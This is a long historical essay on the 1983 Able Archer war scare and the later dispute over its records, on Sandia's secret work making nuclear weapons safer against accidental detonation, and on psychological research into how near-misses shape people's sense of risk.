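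Unlike Petrov, who had an alarming report and disbelieved it, Perroots had only part of one. He admitted this freely, writing that if he had known then what he found out later, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given". Two officials who reviewed his memo for the CIA's leadership noted the paradox that he believed he had made a correct judgement for the wrong reasons. Faster reporting from Poland, the obvious remedy, might have led to an American alert and made things worse. The reviewers thought that commanders in Europe also needed timely advice from Washington about what the other side was thinking.

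Perroots arranged for the most secret intercepts to reach the warning centre in Germany that had not been receiving them. He spent six months lobbying other intelligence officers, and suggested moving the exercise away from the November holiday. These were repairs like NORAD's, and he made his case only to people with the right clearances.

### Six years to a second opinion

Reagan's daily intelligence briefing did not mention Able Archer or the Soviet reaction during the exercise. On 30 December 1983, the CIA judged that Moscow did not expect a near-term military confrontation and was "playing up the 'war danger'" to stop the missile deployments, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

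The British took the Soviet fear more seriously. Their source was Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for them. In the spring of 1984 they passed his reports of it to Washington, which received them coolly. Some American officials suspected the Foreign Office of using the story to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles.

The CIA led a formal review of the Soviet reaction to Able Archer. In May 1984 Fritz Ermarth, its senior analyst for the Soviet Union, produced an estimate concluding that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Ermarth and his colleagues acknowledged that the reaction had been elaborate and "somewhat greater than usual". But because the Soviets had put only selected air units on alert, they inferred that Moscow had not really expected an attack. They were confident of this even though they conceded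 that they had not been able to examine in detail how the Soviets had read NATO's exercises. A second estimate in August reached the same conclusion.

The State Department then sent NATO allies a version of the May estimate with every mention of Able Archer removed, although worry about Able Archer was the reason for writing the estimate. The editing was careless, and the allies' version referred to three sources of uncertainty but listed only two. The omission of Able Archer may partly explain why NATO's own historian later found that no senior participant in the exercise remembered any war scare.

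William Casey, the director of the CIA, was less sure than his analysts. On 19 June 1984 he wrote to Reagan about "a rather stunning array of indicators". He argued that several of the Soviet measures had been expensive, and that a government that was only bluffing would prefer cheaper ones. The Soviet army had, for example, kept the trucks it usually lent for the harvest. The argument was good, but the next day Ermarth and a colleague drafted talking points for Casey that retracted most of it.

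Gordievsky escaped to Britain in 1985 and gave a much fuller account, with KGB documents. By 1988 American analysts accepted that at least some Soviet leaders had thought a surprise attack possible, but they put their reassessment in an annex not meant for policymakers. Perroots, who now ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, sent out his memo as he retired. In it he asked whether analysts who said they would have detected a real alert were "whistling through the graveyard". The CIA's reviewers replied that he had raised no new issues, but granted that his concerns about warning were legitimate.

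The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders with access to secret files, investigated the case. Its members and staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. In February 1990 the board reported to President George H. W. Bush that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board had little doubt that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer", but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge".

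It therefore took more than six years to recognise the danger, if there was one. The board's best criticism holds even if Ermarth was right about Soviet thinking. The analysts of 1984 had explained away the facts that did not fit and offered a single forecast, without saying what might follow if it was wrong. The board wanted estimates on matters of national survival to set out rival explanations and compare the risks of acting on each.

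### Was the fear real?

Nate Jones, who spent more than a decade at the National Security Archive seeking records of the exercise, thinks the board was right. Miles thinks the board was wrong and that a false story has spread because so many writers rely on Gordievsky and on one another. They disagree more about what each kind of evidence can prove than about what happened.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
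|---|---|---|
| American intercepts and photographs | What Soviet air units did, and when | Why their commanders ordered it |
| Gordievsky's reports and KGB documents | What KGB headquarters told its officers to look for | What the generals or the political leaders believed |
| East German and Czechoslovak archives | How Soviet allies read the exercise, and how far RYaN had got | What Andropov and the Soviet General Staff said in private |
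| Later interviews with Soviet officers | What participants remembered, or wanted to be remembered | What they thought in November 1983 |

Miles is most convincing on RYaN. The board had described a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded reports that made them more anxious. Miles found that RYaN was mainly a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence, and that the KGB ran it from a research institute. The services were still arguing about what signs to look for, and did not settle the final list of 292 signs until 1986. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

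Jones's side quotes from the same East German file, in which Kryuchkov also says that some KGB officers abroad already had to report on signs of attack every two weeks. So the KGB had started collecting alarming reports, though the computer model was unfinished. Nobody has shown that the leaders trusted those reports enough to act on them.

The allies' records are calm. East German officers knew the script in advance and wrote that the nuclear part reflected the purpose of the exercise, not NATO's view of the world. East Germany's best spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, held its next two meetings on 15 and 24 November and spent them mostly on domestic business, although it had called an emergency session over the airliner in September. Miles also points out that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise turned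 to nuclear weapons, which would have been a strange moment to relax if anyone had feared a real strike. (The board had the halt in flying last until the 10th, so the timing may be less neat than this.)

The National Security Archive objects that Andropov was seriously ill and governed from his hospital bed, so the Politburo's minutes would not record the important conversations. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits, and that most of the men Andropov would have summoned have since denied that there was a scare. The Archive also argues that Soviet officers may not have recognised the name "Able Archer" when interviewers used it, because they called the whole series of exercises Autumn Forge. This explains why some officers did not remember it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy chief of the General Staff, did not remember Able Archer but thought Autumn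 Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. It can't explain every such answer, since a Soviet military journal printed the name "Able Archer" in Russian letters three months after the exercise.

That journal was confidential, and it provides some of the better Soviet evidence of real fear. An officer wrote in it that NATO's exercises had come so close to real conditions that they were hard to tell from preparations for attack. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, had made the same complaint in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, on 19 November, but he had every reason to exaggerate during a campaign against NATO missiles. The officer had less reason to exaggerate because he was writing for other officers, although he attributed the remark to "Western military observers".

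Both sides have also quoted selectively. Miles cites General Viktor Yesin, who helped direct Soviet medium-range missiles, as saying that commanders knew NATO was only exercising. In the Archive's text of what seems to be the same interview, Yesin goes on to say that "we couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a nuclear strike. To show that Andropov was not expecting an attack, Miles quotes him as saying in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. In the Archive's translation, Andropov's next words are "Maybe I am wrong." On the other side, Jones and colleagues announced that the board's report "reveals that the 1983 War Scare was real", which is much firmer than the board's own wording.

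The alert itself is not in dispute, and the evidence for it does not depend on Gordievsky, who knew nothing about it. It seems more likely to have been a precaution than a signal. Miles reads it as routine counter-signalling, in which the Soviet Union showed it was ready because NATO had done the same. But the Soviets hid the halt in flying so well that the Americans took a week to notice, which would have made it a poor signal. Miles also found that Soviet missile crews were told to be watchful because of the 7 November holiday. Soviet commanders may have thought an attack very improbable and still not wanted to be caught with their aircraft unarmed.

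The Archive concedes that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. Jones thinks Soviet leaders were both frightened and making propaganda out of it, as the National Security Archive (2013) put it when it published his first collection of documents. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, largely accepts Miles's case but asks how reassuring it is. If Able Archer was a familiar exercise that Soviet officers understood, its peaceful end is weak evidence of what would have happened in a real crisis.

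### Did the scare move Reagan?

What Reagan believed matters more for policy than whether he was right. Torigian notes that Miles himself, in a 2020 book, accepts that Reagan sought steadier relations partly because he believed there had been a Soviet war scare. The two sides of the dispute therefore agree more about how this belief affected Reagan's policy than about whether the scare was real.

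Reagan's diary is the main evidence. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, he wrote that he had talked with George Shultz, his Secretary of State, about setting up a small group of Soviet experts and new channels to Moscow. He felt that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government should assure them, without going soft, that nobody in Washington meant to attack them. In a speech on 16 January 1984, he stressed the two countries' common interests and called for dialogue. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that this was a sudden change of policy caused by the shocks of the autumn, including Able Archer.

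Fischer was right to stress the date, because Mikhail Gorbachev did not come to power until March 1985 and his reforms can't explain a speech given 14 months earlier. It is harder to show that Able Archer in particular prompted the speech. The diary entry does not mention the exercise or the alert, and the British did not press Gordievsky's account on Washington until the spring, after the speech. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, wrote in the month of the speech that the Soviet leadership was "not overly nervous" about an immediate armed confrontation. Matlock's other sources spoke of paranoia and fear of war in Moscow, and he had passed some of this on in December, but it concerned the general mood.

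Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, gave two different accounts. In December 1988 he told an intelligence official that he had discussed the Soviet fears with Reagan several times, and that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either "paranoid in strange ways we could not let bother us" or pretending, in which case there was even more reason to ignore them. He said the January speech was a natural step in a "long-planned shift", because Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second. But in 2009 McFarlane told Nate Jones that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November.

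The National Security Archive thinks Reagan's diary contradicts McFarlane's earlier account, but it does so only in part, since Reagan calls the Soviets paranoid in both. The difference is that in the diary he wants to do something about it. The diary deserves more weight because Reagan wrote it at the time and for himself, while McFarlane may have wanted to defend the idea that the administration had followed a plan. McFarlane's later story is harder to believe, because he told it 26 years after the event and the intelligence agencies were telling the president almost nothing about the alert that week. McFarlane could have seen the first intercept himself, but no known record shows that Reagan saw it.

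Reagan had other reasons to change course. In October he had watched an advance copy of the television film *The Day After*, which left him "greatly depressed". *Unfriendly Exchange* (Lewis, 2026) attributes whatever worry Reagan felt about nuclear war that autumn to the film. The shooting down of the airliner had shown how easily a mistake could kill people. The first new missiles reached Europe that November, so Reagan could negotiate without seeming to have given way, and he faced an election within a year. These reasons arose too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

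The case that Able Archer changed policy is stronger for 1984. In March Reagan was still unsure, and asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or were just "huffing and puffing". No record of the answer has turned up. By June his officials had been arguing about the alert for weeks. On 14 June he wrote in his diary that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he wanted to meet the new Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, to find out. After reading Casey's memo a few days later, he called the events "really scary". In his memoirs he said he had been surprised to learn that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike, but he did not mention the exercise.

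It appears that Reagan was already inclined to talk to the Soviets and that the scare gave him a better reason. But Chernenko died before any meeting took place, and Reagan's first summit, with Gorbachev, did not take place until November 1985, a month after Gordievsky's full account began to circulate in Washington. No published order on alert levels, war plans or launch on warning mentions Able Archer as its cause. The scare seems instead to have influenced Reagan's own view of the Soviets. That may have mattered more than a new directive, but it left nothing for Congress to debate or for a later president to inherit.

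### From the *Sunday Telegraph* to the missing pages

The *Washington Times* published the first public account of the Soviet reaction in June 1984, much earlier than most histories suggest. Its short article, based on a leaked CIA review, had no visible effect. The agencies had just concluded that there was nothing to worry about, so readers would have learned of an odd Soviet reaction that the experts had already explained.

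The alarming version appeared on 16 October 1988, when the *Sunday Telegraph* in London published "Brink of World War III: When the World Almost Went to War". The article drew on Gordievsky's story, which Gordon Brook-Shepherd told in a book that year. Gordievsky repeated it in his own books, and a journalist revealed in 1991 that the advisory board had written a report. When the *Telegraph* article appeared, Reagan and Gorbachev had already signed a treaty to abolish the Pershing IIs and the Soviet missiles that the Pershings were deployed to counter. As with Petrov, the public heard about the danger when the dispute behind it was nearly over.

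The National Security Archive requested the board's report in 2004. A government appeals panel released it in October 2015, with many passages still blacked out. The National Security Agency had responded to an earlier request by withholding 81 relevant documents and sending a printout of the Wikipedia article on Able Archer. The State Department published the text of Perroots's memo in its official history in February 2021, and the Archive announced the publication in *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021).

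The Archive sued the CIA for a copy of the original memo, arguing that the text was already public. In 2022 the State Department removed the volume from its website, according to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*. In 2024 an appeals court upheld a ruling that the CIA could withhold the original, because the agency had not been properly involved in the publication. When the volume returned in January 2025, it no longer included the 15 pages with Perroots's memo, the CIA's reply and McFarlane's recollection. Reader Supported News' *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History* reports that a short note stated that the pages were missing but gave no reason, and that the introduction had been changed to direct readers to a less detailed passage.

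Nobody seems to have reported this publicly until Nate Jones, by then at the *Washington Post*, wrote about it in November 2025. It is the first known case of the department removing declassified records from the series after publishing them. Officials told the *Post* that the courts had upheld withholding the information and that they were "not required to provide public notice". But the lawsuit concerned the CIA's copy of one memo. The judges had not told the department to withdraw the text it had printed, and two of the three records it removed were not part of the lawsuit.

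The deletion could not make the memo secret again, because the Archive had kept the pages and posted them the day after the *Post* story. It drew more attention to the memo, some of it inaccurate. The Daily Beast quoted a warning that the exercise had brought the country "closer to nuclear war than most realized". Perroots was more careful in the deleted pages, where he wrote that it was "uncertain how close to war we came" and doubted whether war had been possible at all.

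The argument has continued into 2026 with *The Six Minute War*, a history by the journalist Michael Dobbs that treats the scare as real and spends little time on the sceptics. Lewis, who studies nuclear weapons at Stanford and reviewed the book in October, suspects there was a scare but thinks it happened only on the Soviet side. His one caution about the book is that telling the story in order makes events seem clearer than they were to anyone living through them. The Americans dismissed the Soviet fears as propaganda at the time and began to worry only after the exercise, as the intelligence came in.

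## What did officials change out of public view?

Engineers at Sandia spent more than thirty years, nearly all of it in secret, trying to make an accidental nuclear explosion less likely. Their work is the best-documented case of insiders responding to near-misses that the public knew little about. They had a good safety design by 1972, but almost half the weapons in the US arsenal still lacked it in 1990. The Pentagon took the most worrying of these off alert only after a newspaper reported the problem.

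### Bombs that were always complete

The Goldsboro bombs were sealed-pit weapons, a type that entered service in the late 1950s with the nuclear material (the "pit") permanently inside the high explosive. The Air Force wanted part of its bomber force fully armed at all times, and a sealed weapon was ready as soon as the order came. Older weapons had a separate capsule for the nuclear material, and while the material was in it, a crash might set off the high explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. If a sealed weapon was in a crash or fire, it could scatter radioactive material over a wide area, and only the safety devices and the design of the explosive itself prevented a nuclear explosion.

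Senior officials were slow to understand this. According to records published by the National Security Archive, President Eisenhower and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs assured the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that the weapons were safe, without knowing that a new design was coming. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built the weapons, had to explain that a crash could now spread plutonium and might force an evacuation. A few months later, a briefing officer told Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

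Sandia was less confident. In February 1959 it completed a secret survey of weapon safety, apparently written by a young physicist named Carl Carlson, who had to extract accident data from reluctant armed services. Carlson put the chance of a weapon going off spontaneously at one in 100 million, but that figure left out human error, which worried him more than faulty parts. He wanted protection against both mistakes and "impulsive or psychotic actions". His options included a lock on the aircraft's arming switch and a separate "war-peace" switch behind glass, like a fire alarm.

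Carlson accepted that weapons on constant alert could never be completely safe and called safety "a matter of playing percentages". He asked the Pentagon to adopt one policy covering every kind of hazard. He also asked it to tell the AEC about every accident, which suggests that the people designing the safeguards could not count on being told when one failed.

### What Goldsboro changed

The most immediate repair after the Goldsboro crash was removing the lanyards. The Air Force had already planned this change, under the name ALT 197, partly because General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had complained about the lanyards in 1959 and wanted an arrangement that suited his crews better. The crash hastened the repair. Sandia's investigators used the accident to argue for speed, and recommended making the change to every bomb of the same family that flew on airborne alert.

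In October 1961 Sandia and the other weapons laboratories produced another safety report. According to the National Security Archive, it recommended that nobody ever be alone with a nuclear weapon, that weapons have coded controls, and that designers isolate the detonators from every source of energy. Isolation became the basis of a much safer bomb, but only after another decade.

### Coded locks and the agreement of 1971

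Two of the best-known nuclear safety measures of the period owed little to accidents. One was the coded lock, later called a permissive action link, which President Kennedy ordered in June 1962 for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. Allied forces were learning to use these weapons, and officials in Washington feared that somebody might seize one or fire it without permission. The locks were meant to stop anyone who lacked the code, not to keep a fire or short circuit from setting off a weapon. In January 1963 McNamara cited the North Carolina crash when he argued for tight presidential control, but Kennedy had already given the order.

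Presidential interest in the locks also lasted longer than interest in accidents. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes Henry Kissinger's 1970 review of old presidential directives. Kissinger, then the national security adviser, reissued the order on locks and cancelled two on safety, one of which had guaranteed the AEC a say in safety matters. The Pentagon and the AEC's successors took 13 years to agree on a replacement. William Stevens had led much of Sandia's safety work and usually sided with its engineers, but he dates these documents precisely and names the people who disagreed.

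The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in Washington on 30 September 1971. It grew out of the talks on limiting strategic arms, and the two governments published it. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or of unidentified objects on its warning screens, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each had to give advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

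The agreement gave neither side inspection rights and let each government judge whether an incident was serious enough to report. No known record shows that the Soviet Union told Washington about Petrov's alarm. The agreement also did not require either government to inform its own public, so Moscow could learn of an American accident before American voters did.

### One in a billion

Until 1968 a typical design requirement limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million, without specifying whether this was per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee through which the Pentagon dealt with the AEC, saw this ambiguity as a political problem. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of them, the overall risk could be as high as one in 100. Stevens writes that nobody in authority could have accepted that risk. Sandia's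 engineers had meant one in a million per accident, so Walske kept that limit for accidents and set a much stricter one for everyday conditions.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by three physicists led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, reprints the main standards. Stevens adds the standard for warheads in flight.

| Situation | Highest permitted probability of a nuclear explosion |
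|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before the crew sends a bomb its first arming signal or launches a missile | 1 in 1,000,000,000 over the weapon's lifetime |
| A fire, crash or other abnormal condition, before the same point | 1 in 1,000,000 per accident or exposure |
| A warhead after launch, before its final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |
| The high explosive goes off at any single point | 1 in 1,000,000 of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT |

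Under the lifetime limit, Walske's calculation for 10,000 weapons gives a total risk of one in 100,000. That figure excludes the risk from accidents, which depends on how many occur. Apart from the single-point rule, the limits cover only faulty parts in the weapon, not a person who sends a real arming signal by mistake.

These secret standards were probably more a response to public accidents than to Goldsboro. The National Security Archive credits the review behind them to two crashes that scattered plutonium, at Palomares in 1966 and Thule in January 1968. Thule came too late to have started the review, because Stevens dates Walske's discussions with Sandia to 1967. Palomares is a more likely cause, since it had already led to an official safety study.

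The Air Force also cut back airborne alert after Palomares and ended it after Thule. Stevens reports that the cutback was supposedly due to cost and the growing role of missiles. The Drell panel found that no American weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since then. The safer bomb design did not enter service until 1977, so before then, keeping the bombers on the ground probably did more for safety than any new component.

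### Strong links and weak links

In 1966 Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer who later became a vice president there, proposed a safety switch that, unlike the arm/safe switch in the Goldsboro bombs, would respond only to a unique signal. A short circuit would be very unlikely to produce that signal.

A group under Stan Spray built this idea into a system called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, which Sandia had developed by 1972. It works like this:

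1. A casing and barriers enclose the electrical parts needed to detonate the weapon. The space inside is the exclusion region, and its walls keep out stray electricity.
2. Power for arming and firing can enter only through two devices called strong links, which cover small openings in the barrier and are tough enough to stay off in most accidents.
3. One strong link closes its circuit only when it receives the coded signal from the operator.
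4. The other closes only when the weapon moves as it would on its way to a target, for instance by spinning or following the right trajectory.
5. A weak link sits in the same region. This is a part the weapon needs in order to detonate, such as a capacitor, and it is designed to fail for good at a lower temperature than would defeat the strong links. A fire should therefore disable the weapon before it can arm it.

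Tests made the designers confident that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If two links fail independently, the chance of both failing is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is Walske's limit for accidents.

Multiplying the odds is valid only if no single accident can satisfy both links. A break-up like the one at Goldsboro might come close to doing so, because Weapon 1 fell much as it would have in an attack. The coded link might then be the only safeguard left, though it would still be much harder to trigger by accident than the switch that held in 1961. The Drell panel considered the system relatively simple and cheap, but warned that nobody could confirm odds of one in a million for every possible accident.

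### From the Fowler letter to 1986

Once Sandia had a better design, its engineers re-examined the weapons already in service. Spray's group burned and crushed old components and found that nobody could predict how their circuits would behave. Peurifoy and Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, decided that they needed a formal record of the problem, and in November 1974 Fowler wrote to the AEC. He asked the government to retire seven types of air-delivered weapon or refit them with the new system, and to replace four others, by 1985. Until then he wanted these weapons on ground alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

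Stevens describes the response as "mostly delaying actions" in the form of further studies. Donald Cotter, then the Pentagon's senior nuclear weapons official, and the AEC's General Ernest Graves both reacted angrily when Sandia showed them its charred parts in a talk. Sandia kept giving the talk, which became known as the Burned-Board Briefing, and some 5,000 people had heard it by 1990.

Some experts disagreed with Sandia. In the early 1980s, the Air Force asked the physicist Harold Smith for a second opinion. He thought that damaged circuits would short out and cut off power to the critical parts, so an old weapon in a fire would probably become a dud. Stevens calls this view "incredibly naïve". Smith may have been right about most fires, but even rare exceptions could push the risk above the limit of one in a million.

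A joint study of the whole arsenal in 1975 and 1976 did not settle how dangerous the older weapons were. According to a secret history Richard Brodie wrote for Sandia in 1987, officials decided that since no weapon had ever detonated by accident, they could do more studies and wait for better weapons. Brodie, a former Air Force officer, had helped draw up Sandia's plan for replacing or refitting the worst weapons. Sandia identified four as urgent: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket.

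In March 1979 the Pentagon accepted Sandia's aims in principle. It agreed to only two of the proposed refits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and excluded 17. It preferred to replace old weapons and would consider refits only if they did not interfere with making new ones. Brodie judged that the arsenal became safer after 1979, but the same four weapons were still a concern in 1986, when his history ended.

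The B61-5 was the first bomb with the new design, but the older F-4 fighter-bomber could not send it all the signals it needed. Designers therefore added an external switch that bypassed one of the bomb's two safety devices. In 1977 the Air Force proposed leaving this switch in the bypass position while the aircraft was on alert. Sandia objected that stray voltages in F-4s had caused several incidents, one of which had operated a bomb's safety component. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the AEC's weapons work, told Sandia to stop writing directly to its headquarters about such rules and approved the arrangement.

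In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told the House Armed Services Committee that the budget contained no money for the improvement programme. Refits did not begin until 1984. In 1985 a presidential task group called the delay "distressing", because the government had known since 1973 how to make the weapons safer. Another panel, led by Gordon Moe, warned in 1988 that attention to safety "has waned".

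### The missile that stayed on alert

By the late 1980s the engineers were most worried about the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile that B-52s carried on ground alert. Its warhead had none of the new safety devices, and people had been raising concerns about it since 1974. The Drell panel feared that a fire could break out during engine-start drills, or that another aircraft could crash into the parked bombers. NORAD's false alarm of 3 June 1980 had sent crews to start their engines in an actual alert.

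In early 1988 Peurifoy invited the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior body that oversaw the arsenal, to a briefing at Sandia, but got no reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the under secretary of energy, who agreed it was serious and said the secretaries of defence and energy should both hear about it. A year later, after an exchange of letters that Stevens calls evasive, Welber's staff drafted a letter to the under secretary, but Welber softened it and sent it to a lower official, who did not answer.

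The deadlock began to break by luck in April 1989, when Senator John Glenn stopped at Sandia during a campaign trip to New Mexico and heard Peurifoy speak. Glenn offered to raise the matter with James Watkins, the new energy secretary, whom he was about to meet. Moe was then hired to brief Watkins and the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, and insisted that Peurifoy come along. A Sandia executive refused to approve Peurifoy's travel, but the laboratory's president overruled him. The government ordered a safety study of the missile that autumn.

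In spring 1990 the heads of the three weapons laboratories told congressional committees that they were concerned. In late May the *Washington Post* reported their testimony and the Pentagon's decision to leave the missile on alert. By early June Cheney had ordered it off the bombers temporarily, and the House Armed Services Committee had appointed Drell and two other physicists, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the whole arsenal. The official study confirmed in July that the missile was not safe enough. Cheney made the ban permanent in December, days before the Drell panel published its report.

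The sequence strongly suggests that publicity was decisive. The end of the Cold War had made the missile easier to give up, but the Berlin Wall had been open for six months when the Pentagon chose to keep it on alert. Stevens gives most credit to persistent individuals, especially Moe, and rejects the idea that the laboratory directors settled the matter. He also lists luck and "a leak to the media" among the causes. The press story probably worked so quickly because the engineers had spent 16 years preparing the evidence and a study was already in progress.

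### Did secrecy help or hinder?

The case for quiet reform is strong when it comes to inventing safeguards. Secret studies produced the numerical standard and the strong links, which no public campaign could have designed. The House Armed Services Committee's panel also praised how quickly officials had modified some nuclear artillery shells after discovering a serious fault. Publishing the details of every weakness could have helped a saboteur.

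Working out of public view, officials were much less successful at getting the new parts into old weapons. At the start of 1990 only 52 per cent of the arsenal had the modern system, and the panel found no technical reason for the delay. Ignorance can't explain the delay either, since thousands of people with clearances had heard Sandia's case. The officials who could order a refit also had to pay for new weapons and keep bombers ready, and secrecy spared them public questions if they waited. But Sparks's testimony in 1980 suggests that telling a congressional committee was not enough to get the weapons refitted either.

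An earlier public scandal might not have ended the delay. In 1974 or 1980 the Pentagon could have argued that it needed every alert bomber against the Soviet Union, and many voters would have agreed. Even in 1990, publicity did not resolve every safety concern. The Drell panel questioned the design of the W88, a new submarine missile warhead. Its conventional high explosive was more likely to detonate in an accident than a newer, less sensitive kind, but the W88 kept it. With the newer explosive, the fully loaded missile would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, lose about a tenth of its range or give up some explosive power.

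Publication did let outsiders check the work. Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, shows that the British government set up a review of its own nuclear weapons in light of the Drell report. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a mid-1990s brief from the Los Alamos Study Group, an American campaign group, concluded that the weapons the United States planned to keep were fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion. It attributed much of the improvement to the retirement of older types. President George H. W. Bush had also taken the remaining bombers off alert in September 1991, which removed the danger of a fire on an armed, waiting aircraft.

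Stevens wrote in his history that the public should understand that the risk of an accidental detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". He had prepared a less detailed version so that more weapons specialists could read it, but the Department of Energy raised its classification, and the public could not read it until 2022.

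## Why is a near-miss so often read as proof that the safeguards work?

The same Goldsboro bomb reassured Bickelman and alarmed Jones, both of Sandia. Both had the facts right, because in any near-miss something fails and something else works. Most people give more weight to the part that worked. The Pentagon did so in 1980 with its argument about "human safeguards", and psychologists have since found the same habit in students, homeowners and NASA staff.

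### Near-misses in the laboratory

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports the best-known experiments. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors each read about the manager of a space project and rated the manager's performance. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it would have failed but for good luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and only the manager whose mission failed got clearly different ratings.

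A second set of experiments tested what people do after a near-miss. Students ran a simulated Mars rover day by day and were paid according to the results. They had to decide whether to drive when conditions might damage the rover's wheels. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data, but students who also read a paragraph about earlier drives that had ended well took more risks.

Dillon and Tinsley found that participants had not necessarily changed their estimate of the chance of failure, but felt safer at the same odds. Lowering the estimate could have been rational, because a rover that has survived several storms may be tougher than its designers thought.

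The effect also appears with more familiar dangers. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who learned of earlier near-misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. According to a press release on Newswise, risk experts behaved the same way.

How a near-miss is described affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, gave people scenarios about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Those who saw the near-miss as a disaster that did not occur took bigger risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind of near-miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable", and thinks the difference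 comes from how dangerous the event feels in memory, not from any new judgement of how likely it is.

But Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant writing for the workplace health association AIHA, points out that the vulnerable version only makes people about as careful as those who never heard of the near-miss. He thinks safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating near-misses as warnings before anything bad has happened.

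### Outside the laboratory

The evidence from real disasters is more mixed. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2019 survey of 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida, conducted while the hurricane was heading towards them. Dorian turned away, and the researchers questioned 255 of the same households again some months later. Average worry about flooding had fallen only from 2.6 to 2.4, and estimates of how likely a flood was or what it would cost had not changed significantly. This agrees with the laboratory finding that feelings change more than estimates. But the test is weak, because people would probably worry less once a hurricane had gone, whatever they had learned from it.

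Dillon also cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who left the coast in 1996 ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. The study found that this unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

Some near-misses frighten people for years. Social Policy Institute researchers found that people whose homes a tornado had just missed adjusted their finances afterwards, and that those with credit to spare seemed especially worried about the next tornado. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, describes the opposite reaction. Insulating foam had struck the space shuttle on at least seven launches before the one that doomed Columbia in 2003, and managers had come to accept the strikes.

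The University at Buffalo (2019) reported on people who had narrowly escaped the September 11 attacks or had a relative who did, such as a brother-in-law who had called in sick. They had sudden, traumatic memories of the attacks more often over the next three years, and more of them probably had post-traumatic stress disorder. They did not have to imagine the disaster because, as with the tornadoes, it had happened to other people. Nobody had ever seen an accidental nuclear explosion, so anyone who heard about Goldsboro had to imagine one.

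### What three failed barriers can prove

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, asked how organisations can learn when the events that matter rarely happen. A pilot who avoids a collision has shown either "the reality of danger in the guise of safety" or "the reality of safety in the guise of danger". Air traffic figures raise the same problem. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reported that aircraft come close to colliding 31 per cent more often at Atlanta than at Minneapolis. Atlanta may be more dangerous, or its controllers may be better at handling aircraft that fly close together.

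March and colleagues described two ways to learn more from a rare event: studying it in much greater detail and simulating what might have happened instead.

Suppose a weapon has four barriers against an accidental explosion and explodes only if all four fail. In an accident, each barrier has a 0.01 probability of failing if the design is sound and a 0.5 probability if it is unsound. For now, assume that the barriers fail independently.

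After an accident, the public hears only that there was no explosion. The probability of no explosion is 1 − 0.01⁴ = 0.99999999 for a sound weapon and 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375 for an unsound one. The first number is only 1.07 times the second, so the news hardly helps anyone tell the designs apart. It would take 36 accidents without an explosion to shift the odds tenfold towards the sound design.

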